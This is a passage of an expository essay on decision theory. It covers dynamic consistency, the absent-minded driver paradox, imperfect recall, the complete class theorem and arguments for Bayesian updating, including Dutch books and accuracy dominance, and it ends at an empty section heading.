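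Judging options by their worst case gives a complete ranking but violates mixture. In the urn problem, suppose the agent will name urn 1 after a green ball and urn 2 after a red one, but has yet to decide what to name after a blue one. Before the draw, planning to name urn 2 on blue gives an expected loss of 3 if the ball comes from urn 1 and 1.2 if it comes from urn 2. Planning to name urn 1 on blue gives 1 and 3.6. The worst cases are 3 and 3.6, so the agent plans to name urn 2. But once a blue ball appears, the worst case is a loss of 10 for naming urn 2 and 6 for naming urn 1, so the agent now prefers urn 1. The same comparison applies after a red or a green ball, so an agent that uses this criterion step by step names urn 1 whatever color it sees.

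Using dominance as the only criterion violates intersection instead. Huntley and Troffaes show this with an abstract example, which we can restate as a walk without a forecast. The walker can take the coat now, for payoffs of (10, 15) in rain and dry weather, or give up 1 unit of payoff to decide later between (9, 14) with the coat and (4, 19) without it. Neither of the later options dominates the other, so both are acceptable when the walker compares only those two. Among all three options, though, (9, 14) is rejected because taking the coat at once dominates it. A walker who delays and then takes the coat has therefore carried out a dominated plan, even though each choice looked acceptable at the time.

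Folding back still finds the right plans in this example. Huntley and Troffaes use a version that keeps a set of surviving plans at each point instead of a single value. Both options survive at the later choice, and at the first choice the comparison with (10, 15) removes (9, 14), just as it does when the walker compares all three plans at the start. In general, folding back needs less than the three properties. Dropping rejected options must never change the verdict on the others, and an option rejected from a short list must stay rejected when the list grows. Folding back also needs half of the mixture property, that a plan is never acceptable if it contains a part the agent would reject on its own branch. Finally, it needs a slightly weaker form of conditioning. These conditions don't require a complete ranking, and several rules for agents with incomplete preferences satisfy them.

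So folding back works as a method of calculation, but this does not show that the agent will carry out the resulting plan. Huntley and Troffaes note that if the agent can change its mind along the way, only its resolve keeps it to a normal-form solution. They suggest that such a solution may be appropriate only when the agent cannot change its mind, for instance because it has instructed others in advance.

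### Randomising once or at every step

The proof for expected utility assumed that an agent can choose its action at one point without fixing its action at another. An agent with a poor memory may not be able to do this. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) group the points that an agent cannot tell apart into information sets. An agent has perfect recall if it never forgets what it knew or did, meaning that any two points in the same information set have the same history of earlier information sets and actions.

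In 1953 Harold Kuhn introduced the distinction between two ways an agent can randomise. It can draw a whole plan by lottery at the start, or it can use a separate random device at each choice point. Kuhn proved that the two are equivalent if the agent has perfect recall. For every lottery over plans, there are step-by-step probabilities that make each course of events just as likely, whatever the probabilities of the chance events, and vice versa.

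To convert a lottery into step-by-step probabilities, we take the plans in the lottery that could have led to a given choice point and calculate what share of their total probability goes to each action. Suppose the walker gives probability 1/3 each to taking the coat without buying the forecast, buying the forecast and following it, and buying the forecast but always taking the coat. Step by step, the walker buys the forecast with probability 2/3, always takes the coat if it predicts rain, and takes the coat with probability 1/2 if it predicts dry weather. Both ways of randomising therefore give the same set of achievable points, on which the complete class theorem relies.

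This equivalence can fail when the agent forgets its earlier choices. Suppose an agent hides a key in one of two drawers and later, having forgotten which, opens one of them. If a lottery chooses between the plans "left both times" and "right both times", the agent always finds the key. If the agent instead flips a fair coin at each step, it finds the key half the time. No other step-by-step probabilities give the same distribution over pairs of choices as the lottery, because the second choice cannot depend on the first.

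### The absent-minded driver

In the drawer example, the lottery can do something that step-by-step randomising cannot, and Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example shows the reverse. A driver in a bar is planning the trip home on a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The two junctions look the same, and at either one the driver cannot remember whether there was an earlier one. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absent-mindedness, meaning that two points on the same path belong to the same information set.

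Without randomising, the driver can only exit at every junction, for 0, or never exit, for 1. Tossing one coin for the whole trip gives an average of these payoffs, so at most 1. But if the driver randomises afresh at each junction and continues with probability p, the expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3. By exiting with probability 1/3 at each junction, the driver might act differently at the two junctions, which no fixed plan allows.

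Step-by-step randomisation can beat every fixed plan only if the agent is absent-minded. Piccione and Rubinstein reproduce John Isbell's 1957 proof of this. If no path passes through the same information set twice, the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities at each information set. The agent can therefore move all the probability at each set to the best action, one set at a time, without lowering the expected payoff. The driver's formula has a squared term because the same probability applies twice on the way to the motel.

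Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that, in general, the expected payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities chosen at each step, and that every polynomial arises from some problem with imperfect recall. Finding the best plan is therefore NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works in every case. An efficient method does exist for problems with perfect recall.

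### What happens to the convex set

The proof of the complete class theorem requires an agent to be able to reach every point on the segment between two plans. An agent that forgets and can randomise only step by step may be unable to do so.

To see the effect, we need a second state. Suppose the driver does not know whether home is at the first exit or at the end of the highway, and gets 1 for reaching home and 0 otherwise. If home is at the end, a driver who continues with probability p at each exit reaches it with probability p². If home is at the first exit, the probability is 1 − p. The achievable points (p², 1 − p) form a curve from (0, 1) to (1, 0) that lies below the straight line joining its endpoints.

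At p = 1/2, the driver gets (1/4, 1/2). No other value of p dominates this, because raising p increases the payoff in one state and lowers it in the other. But no prior makes p = 1/2 optimal. If q is the probability that home is at the end, this plan has an expected payoff of 1/2 − q/4. Never exiting gives q and always exiting gives 1 − q, so the better of these gives at least 1/2. The p = 1/2 plan reaches 1/2 only if q = 0, and then always exiting gives 1. The plan is therefore a counterexample to the theorem, much like the safe action for an agent without a coin.

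Forgetting has the same effect even without absent-mindedness. Suppose a thief will search one of the two drawers before the agent returns for the key, and the agent does not know which. If the agent flips one fair coin to choose where to hide the key and another to choose where to look for it, it recovers the key with probability 1/4 whichever drawer the thief searches. No other way of choosing step by step dominates this, although hiding the key and looking for it in the drawer that the thief is less likely to search recovers it with probability at least 1/2.

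Tossing a coin in advance can make the achievable set convex again if the agent can remember the result. The driver might toss a fair coin in the bar and tape a note with the instruction to the dashboard. This gives (1/2, 1/2), which dominates (1/4, 1/2). If the driver can use such a lottery to choose among all values of p, the set is convex and every undominated plan is optimal under some prior.

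But the driver is now mixing infinitely many plans, so the prior may have to give some state zero probability. Suppose we add to the original payoffs a second state in which home is at the first exit, so that the payoffs are 4 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 1 at the motel. Continuing with probability 2/3 gives an expected payoff of 4/3 in the original state, more than any other probability gives, and 16/9 in the new one. If the new state has any positive probability, the driver should exit slightly more often, because near the peak this barely lowers the expected payoff in the original state but clearly raises it in the new one. The plan is therefore undominated but optimal only for a driver who is certain of the original state, just as (1, 0) was on the disc.

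### At the junction

The driver's best plan in the bar is to exit with probability 1/3. People disagree about whether the driver should still want to follow it at a junction. The simplest case is a driver who cannot randomise and so plans never to exit. On reaching a junction, this driver thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting then gives 0 or 4, so 2 on average, while continuing gives 1. The driver wants to change the plan, even though their preferences have not changed and they knew in the bar that they would reach a junction.

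Randomising does not remove the problem. A driver who exits with probability 1/3 reaches the second junction on two trips out of three, so three fifths of all arrivals at a junction are at the first. Suppose the driver, on reaching a junction, takes 3/5 as the probability that it is the first and chooses a new exit probability for this junction and any later one. The best choice is 2/3, which seems to raise the expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But from the start of the trip, exiting with probability 2/3 is worth 1. The only exit probability that the driver would not want to change at a junction is 5/9, which is worth about 1.19 at the start, less than the 4/3 from exiting with probability 1/3.

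The review changes the driver's behaviour at this junction and the next but holds fixed the chance of being at the first, even though that chance depends on how often the driver exits. Aumann, Hart and Perry conclude in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the considerations in the bar and at the junction differ but are not inconsistent. In their view, a driver at one junction can decide only what to do there and must take the behaviour at the other as given. If the driver exits with probability 1/3 at the other junction, exiting now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 1.6, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

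Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, reply that this assumption is plausible but not compulsory. The two junctions look identical to the driver, so a decision to exit now is some evidence about what the driver will do at the next one. They describe several other proposals that also lead back to 1/3, each with its own assumption:

- Joseph Halpern lets the driver reconsider only on first reaching the information set, so the driver is always at the first junction when reviewing the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein find it hard to see why a driver who confirms the plan should rule out being at the second.
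- Itzhak Gilboa replaces the driver with two agents, either of whom may have to act first. This game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other never does. It is worth 2, which the original driver cannot achieve. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) constructs a formal version of Gilboa's reading and proves that it has perfect recall, so it avoids the difficulty by changing the problem.
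- Battigalli (1997) lets the driver change the current action, and later actions only at points that the original plan would never reach. Piccione and Rubinstein accept this for a team whose members cannot communicate, but point out that an officer who cannot describe a battlefield may still be able to send the order to fire.

Tewolde and colleagues show that the answer depends on combining a way of forming beliefs with a matching view of what a choice affects. One combination is causal decision theory with what they call generalised thirding. The driver counts arrivals, as in the figure of three fifths, and assumes that a change now leaves behaviour at other visits as it was. The other is evidential decision theory with generalised double halving. The driver counts each trip once, however many junctions it includes, and assumes that a change now goes with the same change at every visit.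 Because every trip reaches a junction, this driver maximises the same formula as when planning in the bar, 4p − 3p². Both combinations recommend exiting with probability 1/3.

Mixing the combinations can lose the agent money. Piccione and Rubinstein consider a problem in which chance decides whether the agent passes one decision point or two, with equal probability. An agent that counts trips gives the single-point case probability 1/2 whenever it is at a decision point. Suppose that at each point someone offers a bet that wins 1.10 in the single-point case and loses 1 otherwise. If the agent treats each bet in isolation, it always accepts, so it wins 1.10 half the time and loses 2 the other half, an average loss of 0.45. If it realises that it would accept twice in the two-point case, it declines. An agent that counts arrivals also declines, because it gives the single-point case probability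 1/3.

The best advance plan always passes both tests, but a plan can pass one of them at every information set without being the best. In an example by Tewolde and colleagues, the best plan is worth 5/4, but a plan worth 0 passes the causal test and a plan worth 1 passes the evidential test. The plan worth 0 passes because the agent would have to act differently at two visits to gain anything. Without perfect recall, checking one change at a time is therefore not enough to show that a plan is the best.

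There is a good case for choosing in advance when a system's designers can settle its plan. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) takes this view for AI systems and teams, arguing that such an agent should judge an action by its effect on the expected payoff as calculated at the start. Tewolde and colleagues mention copies of one program that act without access to each other's information, and a driving assistant that may not store data about the person at the wheel. Piccione and Rubinstein also think the absent-minded driver should commit to the best advance plan, but they doubt that a driver who maximises expected payoff afresh at each junction will necessarily follow it.

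The driver's belief at the junction also differs from the posteriors in the earlier examples. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) note in *The Forgetful Passenger* that absent-mindedness can change an agent's probabilities without any new information. Piccione and Rubinstein trace the difficulty to the notion of a state, which in the standard theory does not depend on what the agent does. Whether the driver is at the second junction depends on what the driver did at the first, so it is not a state in this sense, and the complete class theorem does not supply a prior for it.

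## When an undominated plan implies Bayesian updating

Unlike the absent-minded driver, an agent with perfect recall can choose each of its actions separately. For such an agent, the complete class theorem can be used to show that if a plan for a finite problem is undominated, there is a prior from which Bayesian updating justifies every choice the agent makes while following the plan. Bayesian updating means replacing the prior with the posterior after each observation. The theorem itself is only about whole plans, so deriving this result about updating requires further premises.

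### From a plan to posteriors

Take a finite problem in which the agent makes one observation x and then takes the action d(x). Suppose the plan d is undominated. The theorem then supplies a full-support prior under which no other plan has a higher expected utility. By the identity in the last section, the value of the plan under this prior is

Σ P(x) · V(x), where V(x) = Σ P(s | x) · u(d(x), s).

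V(x) is the expected utility of the planned action under the posterior after x. As the last section showed, a plan that is best at the start stays best at every point it has a positive chance of reaching. Because the prior gives every state a positive probability, P(x) is positive for every observation that is possible in at least one state. So after every such observation, the planned action has the highest posterior expected utility. If the plan randomises after an observation, all the actions it might take there tie for best.

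The full-support prior matters because, for example, a walker who is certain that tomorrow will be dry loses nothing in expectation by planning to go without a coat even if a free and perfectly accurate forecast predicts rain.

The converse also holds. If an agent starts from a full-support prior and, after every observation, takes the action with the highest posterior expected utility, its plan has the highest expected utility under that prior and is therefore undominated. So a plan is undominated exactly when a single full-support prior justifies all its choices. The choices on different branches are linked because the same prior must justify each of them.

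Now let the agent observe and act several times. A history is the complete record of observations and actions up to some point. Its probability in a given state is the product of the probabilities of each observation and action, given the record before it. The action probabilities come from the plan and depend only on that earlier record, so they are the same in every state and cancel when we calculate the posterior. The agent therefore learns nothing about the state from the fact that it chose an action, although the action may affect what it observes next.

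The agent reaches the same posterior whether it updates after each observation or once on the whole record. In the coin problem, for example, the posterior depended only on the current lead.

The argument for a single observation then applies to every history that the agent can reach in at least one state by following the plan. It does not determine what the plan prescribes at histories that the agent cannot reach this way.

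### What the argument assumes

The theorem needs a finite problem, payoffs on a utility scale, and the freedom to randomise among plans. The step from the prior to the posteriors adds the following premises:

- The agent can change its action after one observation without changing it after another.
- Utility is separable, so what the agent does or would have done after one observation does not affect the value of its action after another.
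- The agent values outcomes in the same way when it acts as when it plans.
- The likelihoods that determine a plan's expected payoff in each state are also the ones the agent uses to update.
- The observations partition the possibilities. Exactly one of them occurs, and the agent knows which.

Without free choice on each branch, an undominated plan can conflict with Bayesian updating. Suppose that a walker who owns a newspaper must leave instructions with a companion who understands only "do what the paper suggests" and "do the opposite". Taking the coat is better than leaving it whenever the probability of rain is above one half. If the walker's prior for rain is 0.1, a prediction of rain raises it only to about 0.31, so the walker would still rather leave the coat. But following the paper is the better of the two instructions, at 17 against 14. This plan is undominated among those available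 and is the best of them under the prior, yet after a prediction of rain it prescribes taking the coat, which is the worse action under the posterior.

A mismatch in the likelihoods has a similar effect. A walker who assumes when planning that the paper is right 80 per cent of the time, but treats it as no better than a coin toss after opening it, will act on the prior instead of carrying out the plan.

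### How much the walk reveals

In the Lake District walk, buying the forecast and following it was optimal for prior probabilities of rain between 0.4 and 0.6. The table shows the posteriors for priors at the ends and middle of this interval.

| Prior for rain | Posterior if the forecast is rain | Posterior if the forecast is dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.27 |

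Each posterior falls on the side of one half that makes the planned choice best. Someone who sees only what the walker does after reading the forecast can infer less, because following it is the best response for any prior between 0.2 and 0.8. Knowing that the walker paid for the forecast narrows this range, since a walker who was nearly sure of the weather would not have bought it.

Doing the opposite of what the forecast suggests makes sense only if the probability of rain is at most one half after a prediction of rain and at least one half after a prediction of dry weather. Given the forecast's accuracy, the first condition holds for prior probabilities of rain of at most 0.2 and the second for those of at least 0.8, so each choice is reasonable under some prior, but no single prior supports both.

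The walker's choices do not show that the walker's probabilities follow Bayes' rule. A walker who starts with a 0.5 probability of rain but underreacts, moving only to 0.6 after a prediction of rain and to 0.4 after a prediction of dry weather, takes and leaves the coat exactly as a Bayesian would. Their choices would differ only in a problem where the best option depends more closely on the exact probabilities.

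Suppose someone offers the walker a bet after each prediction that wins 3 if the prediction is right and loses 7 if it is wrong. The bet is attractive only to someone who gives the predicted weather a probability above 0.7, so the underreacting walker declines it after either prediction and gets 0. Always accepting gives an average of 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 7 = 1 whether it rains or stays dry, so always declining is a dominated plan. A Bayesian who knows the forecast's accuracy accepts the bet after at least one of the two predictions, whatever the prior.

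The more decisions an undominated plan covers, the more tightly it constrains the posteriors. If the walker has to respond to bets at many different odds, the odds at which they start to accept a bet on rain must be about 16 times as high after a prediction of rain as after a prediction of dry weather, because the first prediction multiplies the odds of rain by 4 and the second divides them by 4. But this follows only if the plan covers all those bets. A walker who only has to decide about the coat can underreact to the prediction without any loss.

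### Weights that are not beliefs

As the bets on rain and sun showed, the theorem's prior also reflects the scale of payoffs in each state. If we double every payoff in rain, following the forecast is optimal for priors between 0.25 and about 0.43, and the odds at each end of this interval are half what they were. A prediction of rain still multiplies the odds by 4, because this factor comes from the likelihoods, which the rescaling does not change. We therefore learn more from the argument about how an agent revises its weights than about where the weights come from.

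The same algebra applies when the weights don't represent one agent's beliefs. *Complete Class* describes a result by Andrew Critch about groups whose members have different beliefs and different values. Suppose each member judges plans by their own beliefs and utilities, and the group chooses a plan that no other plan improves on for some members without harming others. The plan then maximises a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. If member i has weight w and gives history h the probability Pᵢ(h), that member's utility after h counts with weight w · Pᵢ(h). The group therefore has to revise its members' influence by Bayes' rule.

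Suppose two partners start with equal weights, and one gives an event a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.2. If the event happens, the first partner's wishes count four times as much as the second's from then on. Both agree to this in advance because each expects to gain. The essay calls the system rather harsh, since someone whose predictions keep failing can lose nearly all their influence. Nobody in the group has to hold the beliefs that the combined weights suggest.

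### When the forecast's accuracy is open

So far we have assumed that the forecast is right 80 per cent of the time. The essay proposed avoiding known likelihoods by making observation errors part of the state. The walk then has four states, one for each pair of weather and prediction, and the plans have the following payoffs.

| Plan | Rain, predicted rain | Rain, predicted dry | Dry, predicted rain | Dry, predicted dry |
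|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast, take the coat | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| No forecast, no coat | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Buy the forecast and follow it | 9 | 4 | 14 | 19 |
| Buy the forecast and do the opposite | 4 | 9 | 19 | 14 |

Doing the opposite of the forecast is now undominated. Under a prior that gives probability 0.4 to each state in which the forecast is wrong and 0.1 to each state in which it is right, doing the opposite is worth 13, compared with 12.5 for either plan without the forecast and 10 for following it. A walker with this prior still updates by Bayes' rule. A prediction of rain lowers their probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.2, because they expect the newspaper to be wrong four times out of five.

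The only plans still dominated are those in which the walker buys the forecast and then ignores it. If the forecast were free, dominance would not restrict learning. Each state now fixes the observation, so the payoff in that state depends only on the action taken after that observation. A plan is therefore undominated exactly when, after each observation, its action is undominated among the actions available there. The choice after one prediction does not limit the choice after the other.

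Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, proves a closely related result about beliefs instead of choices. An analyst observes a large group of people who share a prior, then receive separate signals and form new beliefs. The analyst sees the prior and how often each posterior occurs, but not what the people thought the signals meant. With finitely many states, the observations are consistent with Bayesian updating as long as the average posterior gives no weight to a state that the prior ruled out, so any pattern of posteriors is consistent if the prior gives every state positive probability. With infinitely many states, there must also be some constant such that the average posterior probability of any event is at most that constant times its prior probability.

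Suppose, for example, that everyone's probability of rain moves from 0.5 to 0.9. Each person may have expected one of two equally likely signals, one pointing to 0.9 and the other to 0.1. If the first signal was in fact certain to arrive, they were wrong about the signals but still updated correctly, and the shared shift is not evidence of a bias in updating. Molavi explains that stricter tests in the literature rest on further assumptions. One test assumes that people are right about how often each signal occurs, so the average posterior must equal the prior. Another, from Eran Shmaya and Leeat Yariv, assumes only that people are right about which signals can occur. Both tests rule out the example.

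The argument from undominated plans therefore depends heavily on the likelihoods. Assuming them presupposes part of the probabilistic reasoning that the argument was meant to support, but if we leave them open, an agent may draw almost any conclusion from an observation and still count as Bayesian.

### Behaviour and mechanism

Even with known likelihoods, the result describes what the agent does, not how it decides. A walker who follows the newspaper out of habit carries out the same plan as one who calculates posteriors. In the comments on *Complete Class*, the reader jessicata makes this point about group decisions. If no alternative is better for everybody, the outcome maximises some weighted sum of utilities, but the weights may be a rationalisation that played no part in finding it.

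Her example is Nash bargaining, which chooses the outcome with the highest product of the parties' gains. Suppose that two people can agree on either of the payoff pairs (1, 10) and (10, 1) or any lottery between them, and that each gets 0 without an agreement. Nash bargaining picks the even lottery, worth 5.5 to each. This lottery maximises the sum of payoffs with equal weights, but so does every other lottery between the two pairs, because the expected payoffs always add up to 11. Equal weights therefore don't explain why the parties chose the even lottery. Abram Demski, who wrote the essay, basically agreed. The criticism applies equally to a single agent's prior.

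This limits what we can infer about how an agent will handle new problems. An agent that actually calculates with a posterior of 0.8 will use that number when someone offers it an unexpected bet, but one that acts well out of habit may have no response ready.

### Losing bets

Other arguments for Bayesian updating, which philosophers usually call conditionalization, start from the agent's beliefs instead of its plan. *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (Pettigrew and Briggs, 2018) compares four arguments for the rule.

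The first two arguments concern practical gains and losses. Peter Brown's 1976 argument assumes that the agent has a prior and maximises expected utility. Planning to update by Bayes' rule then has at least as high an expected utility as planning to update in any other way, whatever options the agent faces after the evidence arrives. Every other way of updating does strictly worse for some set of options. The walker who underreacts, for example, does worse when offered the bet on rain that wins 3 or loses 7. At the start, planning to accept this bet after a prediction of rain is worth 0.4 × 3 − 0.1 × 7 = 0.5, but the walker will decline it.

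Brown uses the same rearrangement as the argument from an undominated plan, but takes the prior as given, while the complete class theorem derives one from the plan. However, Brown obtains a conclusion about the agent's beliefs by considering every set of options the agent might face.

The Dutch book argument over time, which goes back to David Lewis, doesn't assume that the agent maximises expected utility in general. It assumes only that the agent regards its probabilities as fair betting prices, both now and later. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together guarantee a loss. Let the underreacting walker believe that the forecast is right 80 per cent of the time, and let a bookmaker know how the walker plans to respond to it. The bookmaker proceeds as follows:

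1. Before the forecast, the bookmaker sells the walker, for 8, a bet that pays 10 if it rains, with a full refund if the forecast is dry. The walker thinks this fair, since rain has a probability of 0.8 given a prediction of rain.
2. The bookmaker also sells, for 0.50, a bet that pays 1 if the forecast is rain.
3. If the forecast is rain, the bookmaker buys back the first bet for 6, which is fair at the walker's new probability of 0.6.

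If the forecast is rain, the walker loses 2 on the first bet and gains 0.50 on the second, for a total loss of 1.50. If the forecast is dry, the walker gets the refund and loses 0.50. A walker who planned to move to 0.8 would sell the first bet back for 8 and avoid the loss.

*Complete Class* criticises this kind of argument because believing something is not the same as being willing to bet on it, and because the agent may never meet such a bookmaker. Dominance in the agent's actual problem would avoid this objection, but as the walk shows, that problem may be too simple to reveal how the agent updates. We can draw strong conclusions about posteriors only by considering many bets, most of them hypothetical, so the complete class argument has less of an advantage here than the essay suggests.

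### Accuracy instead of money

The other two arguments that Pettigrew and Briggs discuss replace money with accuracy, meaning how close the agent's probabilities are to the truth. A common measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the truth value, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. For a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.04 if the proposition is true and 0.64 if it is false. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means anyone with coherent probabilities expects their own to be more accurate than any alternative.

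Hilary Greaves and David Wallace used this property in 2006 to show that the agent expects Bayesian updating to give the lowest inaccuracy of all plans for responding to the evidence. After a prediction of rain, the walker's conditional probability of 0.8 has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, compared with 0.20 for moving only to 0.6. Their argument is the same as Brown's, except that they measure value by accuracy.

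Pettigrew and Briggs ask why the prior should have this authority. If its authority comes from the evidence, the argument covers only people whose priors the evidence supports. If it comes from being the agent's own prior, updating differently may be foolish, but it is not inconsistent, since a plan with worse expected accuracy can still turn out to be more accurate. The argument also assumes that we should minimise expected inaccuracy, which critics of expected utility reject.

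Pettigrew and Briggs therefore offer an argument from dominance. They score the prior and the updating plan together by adding their penalties. Suppose the walker gives probability 0.8 to the forecast being right, but plans to give it 0.6 after reading either prediction. If the forecast is right, the penalties are 0.04 and 0.16, for a total of 0.20. If it is wrong, they are 0.64 and 0.36, for a total of 1. A walker who gives 0.7 at both times has a total of 0.18 or 0.98, which is lower in either case. With even odds of rain, the prediction carries no information about whether the forecast is right, so Bayes' rule requires keeping the probability at 0.7.

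Keeping the prior of 0.8 and updating by Bayes' rule would give the walker a total of 0.08 if the forecast is right and 1.28 if it is wrong. This does not dominate the original pair. The argument therefore shows that the prior and the plan must fit together, but not that someone with a given prior must keep it and update from it.

The proof uses a convex set, much like the proof of the complete class theorem. For the Brier score, we write the prior and all the planned posteriors as one list of numbers. For each state, we copy the list and replace both the prior and the posterior the agent would adopt in that state with the truth values there. The other posteriors stay the same. If the prior and posteriors are all coherent, the agent plans to update by Bayes' rule exactly when the original list is a weighted average of these copies.

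If it is not, the list lies outside the convex set that the copies span. Moving it to the nearest point of the set brings it closer to every copy. The original list differs from each state's copy only in the entries that count in that state, so its squared distance from the copy equals its inaccuracy there. The new list may also differ from the copy in other entries, which can only add to the distance, so its inaccuracy is at most its squared distance from the copy. The new list is therefore less inaccurate than the original in every state. A further step shows that some pair that obeys Bayes' rule also dominates the original pair.

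*Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization* (Nielsen 2021) simplifies that further step and finds a mistake elsewhere in Pettigrew and Briggs's theorem, which claimed that no coherent pair that obeys Bayes' rule is ever dominated, even weakly. Nielsen's counterexample has three possible worlds, and the agent gives the first a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule does not determine what to believe on learning that the first world is actual, so the agent may plan to become certain of the second. This plan counts as conditionalization but has a penalty of 4 in the first world. A plan to become certain of the first world instead has no penalty there and does equally well in the other two. States with zero probability cause the same difficulty in the complete class theorem. Nielsen proves corrected versions of Pettigrew and Briggs's theorem that still support updating by Bayes' rule.

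The argument also depends on adding the two penalties. Sceptics may reply that only accuracy at a given time matters, so someone who is consistent today has no duty to agree with what they thought yesterday. *All About Actual Accuracy Dominance* suggests that the agent holds both the prior and the plan at the start, so the sum combines penalties for two kinds of attitude at one time rather than for inaccuracy at two times.

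Rooyakkers (2025), in *Dutch Strategies, Accuracy-Dominance, Lockean Beliefs, and their Plannings*, asks whether an agent who simply believes some propositions, as well as assigning probabilities, must plan to believe exactly those whose probability given the new evidence is high enough. With a threshold of 0.75, the Bayesian walker with an even prior would then plan to believe that it will rain if the forecast says so, but the underreacting walker would not.

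### Planning to update and updating

Even if an argument shows that we should plan to update by Bayes' rule, we might not update that way when the evidence comes. Pettigrew and Briggs compare this with someone who buys cinema tickets in the morning and sells them at a small loss in the afternoon. They would have been better off never buying the tickets, whatever happened. But they may have changed their mind, which is not irrational. To get from planning to acting, one could add a principle that Sarah Paul calls diachronic continence, on which it is irrational to abandon a plan when nothing unforeseen has happened.

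Similarly, the argument from an undominated plan shows that the planned action maximizes expected utility under the posterior from some prior. An agent that keeps that prior and its utilities will want to take that action, but the argument does not show that the agent must keep them.

Arguments from dynamic consistency assume that an agent acts as it planned. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility before and after an observation x, and never wants to depart from its best plan. Consider plans that differ only in what they yield after x. At the start, the agent compares them by weighting their difference in utility in each state s by P(s and x), the probability that s and x occur together. After observing x, it weights the same difference by its new probability for s. If the two comparisons always rank the plans the same way, the new probabilities must be proportional to P(s and x), which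 is Bayes' rule. The underreacting walker violates the premise by planning to accept the bet on rain and then declining it.

Hanany and Klibanoff (2008), in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, describe dynamic consistency as the primary justification for Bayesian updating. The argument assumes that the agent still maximises expected utility after learning something. For agents that judge plans differently, such as by the worst case, Hanany and Klibanoff show that consistent updating may have to depend on the original plan or the options that were available, as well as on what the agent believed and observed.

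Some arguments from dynamic consistency to Bayesian updating start from weaker assumptions. Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, drop Leonard Savage's axiom that a choice between two options does not depend on any outcome they share. They keep his other axioms, add dynamic consistency and still conclude that updating must be Bayesian. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, derives expected utility and Bayesian updating together from axioms about preferences before and after new information. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, notes that such results also assume forward-looking choice, and that nearly all of them assume that an agent judges a plan only by its payoffs in each state. The complete class argument also compares plans only by those payoffs.

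### Evidence that does not form a partition

According to Pettigrew (2020), Michael Rescorla pointed out that the standard arguments for Bayesian updating assume that whatever an agent becomes certain of is true. Rescorla gave a Dutch book argument that doesn't need this assumption, and Pettigrew extends the accuracy-dominance argument in the same way.

The assumption that evidence forms a partition is harder to give up. Nielsen cites papers by Miriam Schoenfield, Dmitri Gallow and Jennifer Carr that argue it is too strong. He agrees that it is not really defensible, although his own theorems use it.

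To see the difficulty, suppose a siren sounds on 80 per cent of rainy days and never on dry ones. A walker notices the siren when it sounds but doesn't notice its absence, and so learns nothing when it is silent. Learning nothing is compatible with both the siren and silence. The walker's two possible pieces of evidence therefore overlap, so they don't partition the possibilities.

Let the prior for rain be 0.6, with the payoffs for the coat as before and no newspaper. On a silent day, a walker who updates only on what they have learned keeps the probability of rain at 0.6 and takes the coat. This walker therefore always takes it, which is worth 12. But the best plan under the same prior is to take the coat only on hearing the siren, which is worth 13.4. Leaving the coat on silent days is consistent with a probability of rain of about 0.23, the posterior given that the siren did not sound.

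The argument from an undominated plan still works here if the agent updates on having received the evidence, and not just on its content. In every case the walker either hears the siren or does not, so these facts do form a partition. The walker can carry out the better plan by habitually leaving the coat at home unless the siren sounds. But a walker who has not noticed the silence cannot work out that morning, from what they have learned, that they should leave the coat at home.

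## Choices at points the plan never reaches

The argument from an undominated plan to Bayesian updating covers only the histories that the agent can reach by following the plan. A complete plan also gives instructions for off-plan points, the choice points that the agent cannot reach by following the plan, and an undominated plan can prescribe something foolish there.

Suppose there are two states. The agent first chooses between Out, which yields 2 in both states, and In, which leads to a second choice between A and B. A yields 3 in the first state and 0 in the second, while B yields 1 and −1, so B is worse than A in both. But the plan "Out, and B if ever In" yields (2, 2), as does "Out, and A if ever In", because an agent that stays out never makes the second choice. The plan with B is undominated, because any plan that chooses In with positive probability has an expected payoff below 2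 in the second state. It is also Bayes-optimal under every prior that gives the first state a probability of at most 2/3.

A full-support prior doesn't help here, because it is the agent's own choice, not the state, that keeps it away from the second decision.

### Small errors at every choice

In 1975 the game theorist Reinhard Selten proposed treating every choice as slightly unreliable. Suppose that at each of the two choices the agent takes the action it did not intend with probability ε, whatever the state. An agent that intends to stay out then reaches the second choice with probability ε. Planning A instead of B there raises its expected payoff by 2ε(1 − 2ε) in the first state and by ε(1 − 2ε) in the second. These gains shrink as ε approaches 0, but both are positive for any ε between 0 and 1/2, so the plan with B is now dominated. If ε is 1 per cent, the expected payoffs are about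 (2.010, 1.980) for the plan with A and (1.990, 1.970) for the plan with B.

With such errors, the agent has some chance of reaching every point in the tree, so the argument about posteriors applies to all of it. However, the errors must be unrelated to the state. If the agent slipped more often in one state than in the other, arriving at the second choice would be evidence about the state. This evidence would not affect the choice between A and B, but it could affect a choice between two actions that are each better in a different state.

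### Testing dominance at each point

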